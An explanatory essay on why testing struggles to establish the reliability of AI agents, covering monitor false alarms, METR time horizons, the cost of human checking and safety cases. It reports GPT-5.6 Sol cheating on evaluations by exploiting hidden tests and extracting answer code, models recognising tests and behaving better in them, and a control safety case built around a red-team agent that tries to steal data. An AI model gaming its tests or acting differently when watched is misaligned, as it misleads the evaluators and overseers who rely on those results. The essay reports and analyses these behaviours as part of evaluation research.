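A monitor can also intervene when the component it checks is working correctly. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had been set to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, so it classified the real readings as a fault and triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as its designers had specified.

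Frequent false alarms can also make people ignore real ones. Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six warning systems meant to keep pilots from hitting the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they often annoyed pilots by warning too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate did not change.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore count both kinds of error in the total risk:

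risk = c₁ × (rate of missed dangers) + c₂ × (rate of false alarms)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two errors. Suppose a driverless car's network would cause a crash once every 100,000 hours, and a monitor prevents 99% of those crashes. The monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million, so the car stops unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If one in 1,000 of those stops causes a crash, the car will crash more than three times as often with the monitor as without it.

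Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. Each additional nine of reliability for the whole car requires false alarms to be ten times rarer or ten times less likely to cause a crash. If one false stop in 1,000 causes a crash, a limit of 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour allows at most one false stop in a million hours. Engineers would need three million hours without a false stop to show that the monitor meets this limit, although they can count false stops without waiting for a crash.

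## General-purpose AI models: where the cost models stop applying

The same language model can be used for many different tasks, such as drafting a contract or repairing a database. Developers also run these models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Suppose an airline wants its refund agent to make serious mistakes on fewer than one request in 1,000. By the 3/p law, the airline must test the agent on 3,000 requests without seeing such a mistake, which might take a day. But the law assumes representative inputs, a reliable oracle, an unchanged version and independent trials. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in service.

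### A mix of tasks that keeps changing

An agent's failure rate depends heavily on what people ask it to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers the company's own use of coding agents, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. If a team split its requests evenly between the two, 48% would fail. If only one request in five were for monitoring, the same agent would fail on 64%. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose 62% in a month, to $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, and the extra work probably included more than one kind of task.

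Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports its results as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 80% horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks on which the agent should succeed 80% of the time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways these tasks differ from real work, including that a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

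In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's results put those task lengths 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. METR timed people with general skills, and a specialist might work up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. An assessor can allow for a known shift in use by running more trials, but nobody knows how far the use of a general-purpose model will shift.

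### Agents that interfere with the scoring

The airline also needs a way to decide whether each refund was right. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, has an answer key, but earlier researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the other 26. Even a perfect score on 26 tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%, at 95% confidence.

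An agent can also attack the oracle. In pre-release testing, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR warns that the model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how evaluators detect and count such attempts. If the oracle always misses a kind of cheating, running more trials won't reveal it.

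Open-ended work may have no automatic oracle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of METR's newer tasks, models designed evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Each trial of this kind takes an expert's time to score.

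### New versions and repeated tasks

Developers replace models before anyone can collect a long failure record. Anthropic's Opus line went from version 4.5 to 5.5 in less than a year. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the documents it can read. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty configuration file. The company had validated its code months earlier and released only new data. Changing a sentence in an agent's instructions carries the same risk. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail.

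Evidence can even go out of date during a single task. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, but the record of the successful check stays in the agent's context.

Random variation in a model's answers doesn't invalidate the 3/p law, which only requires the trials to be independent and equally likely to fail. Repeating the same tasks is more of a problem. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and its revised suite has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). That makes about 1,800 attempts per model, but they may provide little more evidence about new tasks than a single attempt at each of the 228 would.

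### Models that can tell they are in a test

A language model may detect that a request looks like a test, whereas a flight controller cannot distinguish a good test rig from an aircraft. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness, as measured in the model's written reasoning, rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also found evidence that this awareness itself made covert misbehaviour less common.

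Suppose a model recognizes a share w of its tests as tests and never fails those, but fails the rest at its in-service rate, F. Its failure rate under test is then F(1 − w). If F is 1% and w is 20.6%, the measured rate converges to about 0.79%. Running a hundred times as many trials would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1%.

If engineers knew w, they could correct for it by running 3/((1 − w)p) trials. That is 26% more than usual when w is 20.6%, and a hundred times as many when w is 99%. A known and constant w therefore multiplies the number of trials by a fixed factor without changing the cost exponent. But engineers can count only the cases in which the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Models may also recognise tests for dangerous behaviour most often, because those situations often look contrived. If a model detects every test of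 a certain kind, running more of them will not show how it behaves in service.

Sampling real use avoids this bias, though any failures then affect real customers.

### From 50% success to 80%, and beyond

On METR's original task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio would be about 3 if the model had the same chance h of ruining its task in every minute. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes would then be e^(−ht), which gives a 50% horizon of 0.693/h and an 80% horizon of 0.223/h.

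METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so the odds of success fall as a power of that length. The table extrapolates both models from the 50% figure, and the second model also uses the 80% figure.

| Success rate | Constant chance of failure per minute | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |
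| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

At high success rates, each additional nine requires tasks about ten times shorter under the first model and 50 times shorter under the second. The bottom rows are not reliable forecasts, because a third model fits the two measurements equally well. In that model, the agent fails on 16% of tasks regardless of length and has a constant chance of failure per minute on the rest. The ratio is again about 11, but no task is short enough for 90% success.

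The ratio is uncertain. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% figure. At the lower end, with the 80% figure unchanged, the ratio would be only 4. The 80% figure isn't measured independently. Both figures come from a curve with two parameters, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes with length for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A small change in success on those tasks could therefore change the 80% horizon a lot.

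According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. The 3/p law gives the same number when p is 0.01. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks have wrong labels or other defects. If 2% were broken, every model's 99% horizon might be measured as zero.

Newer models have longer horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at 4 hours, about nine times that of Opus 4.5.

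Progress looks slower when measured in nines. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The failure rate therefore fell from 77% to 54%, a gain of about 0.15 of a nine. On tasks of four to eight hours, the failure rate fell from 87% to 65%, or 0.13 of a nine. Nines show little progress for systems that still fail half the time, because doubling a low success rate removes only a small share of the failures.

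### Running the same task again

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones.

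Their measure of consistency for one task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs and 1, the maximum, if it fails in all five, so the measure has to be read alongside the success rate.

The cost of avoiding failures depends on whether they are random. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time, independently on each run, and a user can recognise a correct answer. Five attempts cost five times as much as one, but the chance that they all fail is only 0.03%. This cuts the failure rate by a factor of 625, which gives a cost exponent of 0.25. But if the agent always fails on the same 20% of tasks, more attempts don't reduce the failure rate.

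The results in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, are closer to the second case. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got all three attempts right on 15 tasks, one or two right on 11, and none right on 22. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, it would have got all three right on about 4 tasks and none right on about 9. As with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, some inputs are much harder than others. On another group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts.

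If the airline's customers can't tell a right refund from a wrong one, the agent must handle every request correctly on the first attempt. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that the chance of k successes in a row equals the single-run success rate to the power k only if the runs are independent. If they are, an agent with a 99% success rate would have a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a mistake.

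### What the trials cost

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If the cost of a trial fell at that rate, a fixed budget would cover 0.7 to 1 more nines of reliability every year, though the exponent would stay at 1. The cost of a trial may fall more slowly, however, because newer models often use more computing for each task and longer tasks take more steps.

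Human work doesn't get cheaper in the same way. METR says that creating tasks and timing people on them were both very expensive. If a person had to complete each test task once, at $100 an hour, the 300 eight-hour tasks for a 99% horizon would cost $240,000, and the 3,000 for a 99.9% horizon would cost $2.4 million. Both figures would double if the tasks were twice as long. Evaluation costs therefore rise as agents handle longer tasks, even if the required reliability stays the same.

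Actual evaluations before release are much smaller. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks in its capability tests.

### When a person checks the result

Shaw argues that most software needs only "sufficient correctness", because handling or ignoring a failure often costs less than preventing it. On this view, language models' lack of very high reliability matters little for most uses, since somebody will read the draft or test the code.

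Suppose doing a task by hand costs 1 unit, checking an agent's answer costs v, and running the agent costs almost nothing. If a person checks every answer and redoes the failures by hand, the average cost per task is v + F, where F is the agent's failure rate. With v at 0.2 and F at 50%, the average is 0.7, which is 30% less than doing every task by hand.

Without checking, each task costs F × D, where D is the average damage from an undetected failure. Dropping the check pays only if:

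F < v/(D − 1)

F must be below 0.2% if a bad refund does 100 times as much damage as the work is worth, and below 0.02% if it does 1,000 times as much. Each tenfold rise in the damage therefore requires about one more nine of reliability before the airline can do without the checker.

Checking also limits the savings. With v at 0.2, one person can get through at most five times as much work, however cheap and reliable the agent becomes. If judging an answer takes as long as producing one, as it may for a research plan, the agent saves nothing. METR expects v to rise as agents improve, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways. It also notes that some tasks are worth automating only above 98% success.

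The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as output grew. Even a diligent checker may miss things that someone doing the work would notice. Shaw visited a chemical plant whose operators had moved into a new central control room. They had less control than the company expected, because they no longer noticed the smells and sounds that used to warn them of trouble.

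Agents could help by flagging answers they are likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their average success rate better than earlier ones did, but on GAIA they are no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

Shaw also warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and that people should require more confidence in them as automation increases and the consequences of failure grow. An airline might start with an agent that suggests refunds to staff and later let it issue refunds itself. The second use needs far more evidence of reliability, even if the model is the same.

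### Which claims in a safety case have numbers

For the most serious harms, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, checking each answer afterwards isn't enough. Some researchers want developers to write a safety case, an assurance case for the claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument, including that the model can't cause the harm, that control measures would prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted not to try.

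An inability argument doesn't depend on how often the model would attempt something harmful, so its cost doesn't grow as 1/p. Confidence in it depends on whether the testers brought out everything the model can do, and the argument stops working once a model becomes capable enough. METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 addressed a capability question of this kind, whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and the result is a judgement without a failure rate. METR says it wasn't checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or whether the model was aligned. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

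OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. These numbers would measure what models can do, so a developer would still have to estimate how often the models fail dangerously. For less extreme risks, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes separate measures for each agent, such as how often it follows the rules. Assessors would set a minimum for each measure before testing.

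Control arguments are the easiest to quantify. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers an agent that might steal sensitive data from the company running it. A red team builds a version of the agent that tries to steal the data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards fail. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance that an attempt succeeds is below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer can then assume the worst case, that the real agent always tries, instead of estimating how often it would. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem, because the test doesn't rely on an agent revealing bad behaviour of its own accord.

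The 1% figure applies only to attacks like the red team's. The case must also show that the red team attacked about as well as the real agent could, and that the safeguards work at least as well in service as they did in the test. More attempts by the same red team would do little to support either claim.
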